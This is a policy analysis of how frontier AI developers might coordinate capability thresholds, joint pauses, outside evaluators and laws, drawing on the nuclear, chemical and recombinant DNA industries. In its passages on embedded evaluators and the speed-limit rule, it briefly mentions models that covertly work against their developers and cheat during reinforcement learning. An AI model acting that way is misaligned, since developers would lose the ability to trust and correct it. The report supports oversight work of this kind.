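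AI developers also write their own targets and mostly grade themselves, so the result is discouraging for voluntary frameworks. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a dozen companies are easier to watch than 180, and each has published a framework under its own name. But King and Lenox could check the chemical companies only because the law made each plant report its emissions, and nobody keeps a comparable record of what the models inside AI companies can do.

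### INPO and its inspectors

US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that membership is voluntary, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors plants' data and sends in inspectors. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that these reviews are "way more intrusive" than the commission's own.

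The NRC and insurers help enforce INPO's standards. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and the commentator Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Operators also have a direct stake in one another's safety, because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes all of them help pay if one has a major accident. Reddy, who compares nuclear insurance with AI, argues that this gave them a strong reason to monitor their peers.

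American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). That increase gives about 50% more electricity per reactor. INPO was not responsible for all of the improvement, and because every utility joined, there are no non-members to compare with members.

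Nuclear utilities had financial reasons to cooperate with INPO. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a plant that followed INPO's advice could make more money. And because the government limited economic competition, a utility that skimped on safety was unlikely to win its neighbors' customers. Some AI safeguards may also pay for themselves by preventing embarrassing incidents, but a halt in training mostly doesn't.

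INPO has also had trouble recruiting newcomers. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. A startup that has never run a reactor hasn't yet seen the savings that INPO brings, and may regard it as more red tape. An agreement among today's leading AI labs could likewise cover less of the industry as new developers caught up without joining.

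### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists have paused a whole line of research at least once. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally give common gut bacteria the ability to cause cancer or resist antibiotics. On July 26, 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking for a moratorium. Every scientist observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

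The pause held for about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and concluded, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued the guidelines in July 1976. They matched precautions to the type of experiment, and some requirements were precise. For example, in one grade of weakened bacteria, on average only one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory.

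Several things made this pause easier than one in AI would be. *Asilomar Conference* notes that it applied only to the most dangerous experiments. Researchers could therefore carry on with other work. The field was small, and the NIH paid for most of its projects and could withhold the money. A scientist who broke the moratorium could have gained a few months' priority over colleagues, but only by publishing the result, which would have exposed the breach. An AI company can profit from an advance without telling anyone how or when it made it.

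Some money was at stake, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the pause. But there was no product to sell yet, and the dangers later turned out to be minimal, so nobody had to hold back for years while rivals profited. Even so, the pause lasted seven months, which is longer than the few months that often separate leading American AI companies.

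### How frontier AI compares

| Case | Could others see a breach? | Could they punish it? | How many had to comply? | What did a defector gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game with a known danger point | Only afterwards | No, but the disaster did | Ten players | Nothing; it lost €9.75 |
| Game with an uncertain danger point | Only afterwards | No | Ten players | €7 |
| AI race game | Yes, after each round | Only by copying it | Two players | About 40 units, in the example above |
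| Responsible Care | Rarely | By expulsion, which the association never used | About 180 companies | The money saved by doing less |
| INPO | Yes, through inspections | Yes, through insurers and the regulator | Every US nuclear utility | Little |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Probably, on publication | Yes, by withholding funds | A small research field | A few months' priority |
| Frontier AI | Releases, yes; internal work, often not | Weakly so far | For a joint pause, every close competitor | Possibly the lead |

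Frontier AI has roughly as few leading companies as an effective club needs, but some of the close competitors are in China, beyond the reach of American insurers and regulators. Outsiders also can't easily see what happens inside a company. For example, they learned from a risk report that Anthropic had been using a model more capable than any it had released. Embedded evaluators could do some of what INPO's inspectors do, if they can look at unreleased models and report what they find.

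Violations are hard to punish. A lab that catches a rival breaking a threshold can retaliate by speeding up, but this raises the danger for everyone, including labs that kept their word. In nuclear power, by contrast, an insurer can refuse to cover a badly run reactor, which hurts only the reactor's owner. If AI companies copied INPO's inspections without the insurers and regulator that back them, they would have something closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program.

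AI differs most from the successful cases in how much a defector stands to gain. Suppose a three-month lead is worth $5 billion, inspectors catch half of all breaches, and a company that is caught keeps its lead. The penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to make a breach unprofitable. If a company that was caught also had to withdraw the model and stop work based on it, giving up what it had gained, a penalty of just over $5 billion would be enough.

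## Agreements between developers on thresholds, outside evaluators and joint pauses

Developers can adopt the same thresholds and let outsiders check their work without a new law, but an agreement to pause together may break existing law. In 2026 their employees and leaders began calling publicly for such cooperation, and in late September six companies signed a short accord at the White House. No company appears to have promised to stop if a rival's model reaches a threshold.

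### A petition, four endorsements and an accord

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

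Many people signed, but their views differed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

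The companies' leaders followed on September 12. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for slower growth in capabilities, and that Musk endorsed it an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that frontier development needed pacing, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

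The endorsements did not specify how much developers would slow down. Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture. Both companies held something back that autumn, though they acted separately.

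On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and guard against unintended hacking.
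2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The board committee could still be useful, since most frameworks leave the final decision to the chief executive. But the four layers concern whether a company's controls work. A company could satisfy all of them while training new models as fast as it can, because the accord sets no capability level at which anyone must slow down.

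### A common minimum threshold

When every developer writes its own thresholds, a lax company can claim to be as committed as a strict one, and the strict company comes under pressure to relax its thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a shared minimum threshold for all companies and a single way of measuring it. Any company could still set a stricter one.

For misuse, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm, which is the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. They estimate how much AI adds to this total and adjust the result for how the developer releases the model. In their illustrative calculation, giving the public access to a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview adds about $68 billion of damage a year. Reducing that below $1 billion would require cutting attackers' effective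 access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them.

Most of these inputs are the researchers' own guesses, and the calculation ignores how AI helps defenders. The conclusion about public release would hold even if the estimates were far off. If defenders prevented all the extra harm from the most common attacks, such as phishing, about $18 billion of extra harm would remain. Whether restricted access is safe enough depends much more on the guesses.

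The proposed threshold for hacking is based on a test instead of the dollar figures. A model gets 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete the whole attack at all.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
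| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Both April models would have crossed the hacking threshold, although only OpenAI's framework had one. A common minimum would have formally required Anthropic to add safeguards, but this might not have changed much that time, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public anyway. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had already decided to treat as High, would have passed under the minimum. A common minimum would therefore have done little to restrain either company that spring, and would matter more for a company with weaker safety practices.

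The rule also has a statistical flaw. To avoid reacting to a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end rises above zero as soon as the model succeeds once. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Labs would have to agree on the number of attempts as well as the test.

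Anterola and colleagues could not propose a numerical threshold for biology. They wanted a test that has not become too easy for models, that several companies accept, and that covers the whole path from an idea to an attack, but they found none. Leading models score about 52% on a virology test, compared with about 22% for experts. However, an attacker's main remaining obstacles are physical work and laboratory skill, and hardly anyone has measured how much AI helps with those. The companies already use similar wording for the lower biological threshold, but they lack a shared way to measure it.

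For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold of progress at five times the usual rate for at least three months. They based it on a comparison of the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's requires double the usual rate, and a year at that rate produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's requires five times the usual rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also produces one extra year of progress, since (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1. Progress at five times the usual rate takes more capable AI, so OpenAI's threshold triggers later, and Anterola and colleagues chose it as the one that every company had in effect already accepted.

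They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, about 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, well short of five times.

This minimum is probably too high to help much, since the near-doubling METR found at Anthropic in November falls far short of it. A company that wanted to loosen its framework could also cite the common figure as the industry norm.

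Developers could also avoid the threshold by changing their release dates. Suppose a new model scores 21 points higher than the last one, released 91 days earlier, an improvement of 5.1 times the baseline rate. If the company waits another two weeks, the measured rate drops to 4.5 times the baseline and the threshold no longer applies. Anterola and colleagues suggest that outside audits might be needed for this reason. Models that a company keeps for internal use, like Anthropic's Model 2, would not appear in the public record.

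No developer appears to have adopted the proposal. Outsiders could check parts of it now, but nobody has the authority to impose it.

### Promises that wait for enough signatures

Labs in a stag hunt could cooperate despite distrusting one another by signing a promise that takes effect only once a certain number of them have signed. Until then, a lab gives up almost nothing by signing, so it doesn't have to guess what the others will do.

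The number of signatures needed for a promise to pause to take effect matters a great deal. Suppose labs A, B and C would each pause if at least two others did, D would pause if at least three others did, and E would never pause. If the promise takes effect at three signatures, A, B and C can sign, and D can then join because three others have. If it needs all five, E can block it by not signing. But the lower threshold leaves E free to keep advancing, and the four labs that paused may not tolerate that for long.

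Such a promise addresses the fear of being exploited, but in a prisoner's dilemma the signers would still need a way to detect and punish cheating. A lab could also sign to earn goodwill while expecting the promise never to take effect.

Efforts to get labs to pause together have mostly lacked this kind of mechanism. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

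Anthropic has come closest to a conditional promise. In a statement Felstead quotes, it said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic was predicting its own behavior, and it didn't say how many other developers would be enough. Anthropic has said that a credible pause needs well-resourced labs in several countries, and rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. If those countries must include China, a single Chinese company could prevent the pause.

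OpenAI's charter contains an older promise that also depends on a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter does not say which projects would qualify or how close to AGI they would have to be.

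### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed in 2023 that all participating labs should stop work if any one model shows a dangerous capability in testing. The plan is meant to keep a lab that tests honestly from falling behind its rivals when it finds such a capability.

In a hypothetical version of the plan, labs A, B and C have each hired the same auditor and promised to stop if it reports a failure at any of them. A is three months ahead of B and C, and five months ahead of D, which has not joined.

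1. On March 1, the auditor finds that A's new model can complete the network attack.
2. A stops training and fine-tuning the model. It also pauses work on similar models, takes any it has released out of use, and holds back related research.
3. On March 2, the auditor tells B and C, which do the same with their own similar models. They can keep selling older, weaker ones.
4. For the next four months, A and the auditor investigate what the model can do. A builds filters and monitoring, and moves the weights to more secure computers.
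5. On July 1, the auditor finds that the model meets the safety standard the labs agreed on beforehand. A resumes work. B and C may resume once they meet the same standard.

If A had paused alone, and all the labs progressed at the same speed, B and C would have finished a month ahead of it. Under the agreement, A can keep its three-month lead over them. But the agreement protects a lab only from rivals that sign it. D did not sign, so A's lead over D shrinks from five months to one, and D would have overtaken A if the pause had lasted more than five months.

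The outcome depends on what counts as a similar model. B's unfinished model is three months behind A's and hasn't failed any test. If the auditor considers it similar, B must stop at once and A keeps its lead. If B may keep training until its own model fails, it will catch up with A by June. A might well refuse to sign an agreement that let it lose its whole lead to companies that had complied. The three labs would have to settle the definition before anyone knew whose model would fail first.

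The plan calls for a pause whenever a model fails, and almost any new frontier model would now fail a fixed test of hacking ability. To avoid pausing for nearly every new model, the labs would also need a series of progressively higher thresholds, or a rule that lets work on a new model continue under safeguards that worked for the last one.

No group of developers appears to have adopted the plan. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra in August 2026 resembled the second step above, but no rival appears to have stopped in response.

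### The antitrust problem

US antitrust law may prevent labs from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most of these agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, which means companies can't defend them by showing that they did some good. Agreements to limit output are normally in this group, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

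The risk depends on what the labs commit to. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their plan, and Felstead assesses each one:

| Version | What the labs commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each lab decides for itself under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab contracts separately with one auditor and stops if any lab's model fails | Serious, but easier to defend |
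| Pausing agreement | The labs contract with one another to stop | Considerable; a court could find it illegal *per se* |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that tells them to stop | None |

The invented case uses the mutual auditor. Objective tests and an independent auditor would help the labs argue that their agreement should be judged under antitrust law's rule of reason. But B and C would still be pausing because A's model had failed, which looks much like competitors agreeing to limit output.

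Winning that argument might not be enough. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general can also sue, so labs could still be sued even if the federal government approved of the pause.

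Commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause work, but they are also evidence that an agreement exists, which makes the pause easier to attack in court. A vague understanding would be safer legally but would give the labs little reason to trust one another.

Sharing test methods raises fewer legal doubts, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Exchanging commercially sensitive information is riskier. Agreeing on a minimum price for safer models, even to pay for safety research, would probably be illegal *per se*. A common threshold could be legal or illegal, depending on what labs agree to do. Agreeing how to measure hacking ability looks like ordinary standard-setting, but agreeing to stop work at a certain score looks like a limit on output.

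This helps explain an apparent disagreement between Altman and Amodei. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Both can be right, because a lab can admit evaluators, improve its monitoring or delay its model on its own, but it may need legal protection to agree with its rivals to limit the pace of development.

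The simplest protection short of a new law would be official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry on the subject. Several respondents asked for protection for AI labs that work together on safety. The agencies could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason, but their guidance would not stop states or private parties from suing.

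Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to this protection because a handful of powerful labs in one country would set the limits for everyone. Cohere competes with those labs, but the concern is reasonable, because a pause that stops the leaders could also stop smaller companies from catching up. Felstead supports an exemption for safety work but says it should be narrow, with conditions that keep companies from using it as cover for collusion.

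### Evaluators inside the labs

A joint pause or a common threshold is of little use if labs can't tell whether their rivals are keeping to it. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key step towards making such commitments verifiable. Anthropic and OpenAI both started evaluator programs in the autumn of 2026, on quite different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

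OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. The organizations get access to some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, but each has a limited task.

| Company and evaluator | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
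| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

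Apollo's terms leave OpenAI some control over whom Apollo talks to and what it publishes. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. According to Apollo's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable.

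These terms are better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post (METR, 2026). The new terms followed hard bargaining. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised evaluators editorial freedom in September, but The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a report that on October 5 they were still seeking strict control over publications, and that talks with Anthropic had shifted by October 8. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

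Critics say OpenAI has not delivered the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

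Whether these evaluators could verify that a model had reached a threshold depends on the company. METR can probably do so at Anthropic, because it sees much of what the company's own assessors see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is giving evaluators deep access because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, including sensitive details of computing power and training. METR would need such details to check whether AI had doubled the rate of progress. The public might see only METR's conclusion, without the numbers behind it.

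None of the four tasks at OpenAI is to check whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold. As thezvi points out, the groups also won't check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Their work on misalignment is useful, but a rival would learn little from it about whether OpenAI had crossed a threshold.

Under the announced terms, no evaluator can halt a training run or block a release. Evaluators can publish their findings, but the company decides what to do. Those findings could still affect rivals, because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on evidence about its competitors, and an evaluator working inside several labs could supply some of it. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, although its task at OpenAI is much narrower. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once, for fear that they would pass secrets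 between them. Evaluators could perhaps get around this by publishing the same short statement about every lab, saying whether any of its models, released or not, had crossed an agreed level.

### Doubts about firms policing themselves

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors, and that banks listen to them because they face the threat of heavy fines. An AI company invites its evaluators and can ask them to leave. Karpf expects the arrangement to end up more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

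Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. A lab that pays them well makes them dependent on it, but they will eventually apply for jobs there if they earn far less than the engineers working beside them. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That addresses the first problem, but METR has no obvious answer to the second.

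Funding is a bigger problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic also hired as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but has said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

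A voluntary arrangement can still make bad behavior embarrassing, which is the best reply to Karpf. If Anthropic expelled METR just before a major release, customers and regulators would notice. But fear of embarrassment is more likely to get a company to make small fixes than to halt training for a long time. A company can also limit what its evaluators see without expelling them, and outsiders might never hear about it.

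METR proposed a partial remedy the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. A company could agree to all of this and still continue training past a threshold, but its evaluators would be free to tell the public and its rivals.

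## Laws and international agreements that could enforce thresholds

An embedded evaluator can publish a warning, but only a law can stop a developer that wants to continue. A law also binds companies that would never sign a joint pause, and companies that obey it don't risk antitrust liability. How much a law restrains developers depends on whether it sets a capability threshold itself, makes each developer keep the threshold it has published, or only requires disclosure. None of the three most important current laws sets a capability threshold.

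### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, test models against them and reduce the risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law leaves each company to decide where to set its thresholds and what to do when a model reaches one.

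The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the act in December, and the final text closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signers define their own risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This condition comes closest to a legal duty to stop, although developers write the criteria themselves.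 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the act still binds it.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that triggers coverage | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Does it set a capability threshold? | No | No | No, but signers must set their own |
| Must a developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
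| May the developer loosen the framework? | Yes, if it publishes a justification within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must explain the change to the EU's AI Office and still judge the risk acceptable |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Enforcement has been limited so far. California does not appear to have announced a fine under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged in a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that OpenAI had violated that law, and OpenAI answered that its framework's wording was ambiguous. A court would find that defense hard to reject, because the company that wrote the framework has the best claim to know what it meant. Only since August 2026 has the European Commission been able to fine developers of general-purpose models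 or order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It does not appear to have used either power against a frontier developer.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations also leaves out some of the most capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. McCandlish said relying on this threshold also meant that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers' models.

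### How enforcing a company's own text can reward a weaker one

Suppose one developer's framework promises to stop training at the threshold for automated research until outside reviewers approve its safeguards. A rival's framework promises only to "consider appropriate measures". In March both companies' models cross the threshold, and the companies keep training without outside review. Only the stricter developer has violated SB 53. If it had copied its rival's wording in February and published a paragraph of justification, it would have complied too.

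The $1 million fine is too small to make the stricter developer keep its promise. If a pause costs a company $1 billion a month, it loses $1 million every 43 minutes. But the law can still discourage strict promises, because a lawsuit over a broken one is unpleasant enough that the company's lawyers will want the promise out of the text. The EU's fines are large enough to matter more. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, which equals the cost of about six weeks of the same pause.

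Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, which suggests that this incentive is real. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites that document as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another that it actually uses. A legislature could respond by setting minimum requirements for all frameworks, or by delaying any loosening of a framework for six months. The delay would be simpler to write into law, because the legislature would not have to decide which capabilities are dangerous.

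### The federal position

No US federal statute sets a capability threshold or requires developers to follow their own. In June 2026 the federal government introduced a pre-release review of new models, but it is voluntary, as is the White House accord.

The government has nevertheless shown that it can take a model off the market. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 19 days in June. There was no published threshold from which Anthropic could have learned in advance what would trigger or end that order. A developer can't prepare safeguards for a rule it hasn't seen, so this power is a poor substitute for a threshold even when the government uses it for good reasons.

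Congress has also argued about whether to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 attempt to do so without setting federal rules in return failed. Amodei now wants any federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and says companies that comply should still face lawsuits over harm they cause through negligence. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, as the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes, but to pass a law they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

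### Testing laws with the power to block a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough and proposed regulating AI models more like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

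In November Amodei extended the idea to models that developers have not released. Under his outline, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could block training as well as release. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. The government could then stop a model above a threshold for lacking the required safeguards, even if it posed no immediate danger.

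This would be an escalation threshold in the original sense, but the developer would no longer write it, judge whether it had been crossed or decide when to waive it. It would also remove the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, at least among American companies, because a lab that stopped at the threshold would know that its domestic rivals had to stop too. Extending the power to training matters most for automated research, because a company can use a model like Anthropic's Model 2 internally and never submit it for release.

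Testing is the weak point, because licensed testers have a reason to be lenient if developers can choose among them. The agency could avoid this by assigning testers to developers. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company couldn't game, and makes a similar complaint about audits. A testing law would therefore need officials who could reject a report even if it met every formal requirement, and courts would have to allow such rejections.

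### How a speed limit would work

Amodei's most unusual proposal targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model does more of the work of building the next. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Alignment and security work would probably get narrow exceptions, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column that summarizes the plan in some detail, notes that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

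A hypothetical example shows the effects and limits of such a rule. Suppose a new model takes 120 days of research to build at today's speed, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous model did. During each waiting period, researchers can use the newest model whose own waiting period has ended.

| New model | Day finished, no wait | Day finished, 14-day wait | Day finished, 90-day wait |
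|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 200 | 205 | 230 |
| Third | 253 | 263 | 310 |
| Fourth | 289 | 303 | 367 |
| Fifth | 313 | 331 | 413 |
| Sixth | 328 | 352 | 449 |

With no wait, each model takes two thirds as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds 360 days, however many models the company builds. Real research would hit other limits first, such as the time experiments take. But Amodei worries about this kind of runaway, and the wait prevents it because the speed of research on any day depends on models finished at least 90 days earlier.

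Progress still accelerates under the 90-day rule, and the sixth model takes only 36 days to build. The waiting periods overlap, so researchers working on the sixth model can already use the third. To cap the speed of progress, a regulator would also have to forbid a developer from finishing one frontier model while another was still waiting, which would keep them at least 90 days apart. In this case, the 90-day rule delays the sixth model by four months, compared with a little over three weeks under Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

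The exceptions would need policing too. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's voluntary rule lets the company itself decide what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work. The two can be hard to separate. For example, a new model might write a tool that catches cheating during reinforcement learning, and the same tool might make the training more productive. Under a law, an evaluator inside the company could read logs of the model's work, and the agency could decide the doubtful cases.

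Labs could also avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps. If "significantly more capable" meant 10 points on a capability index, a lab could train a series of models 6 points apart and never have to wait. To prevent this, the regulator would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait. The second model in the series would then be 12 points ahead and would trigger the rule.

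### Measuring progress by how well a model predicts text

Any such rule needs a measure of capability that a company can't easily manipulate. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed comparing developers by pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 37% every time, and 0.76 to giving it 47%. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.

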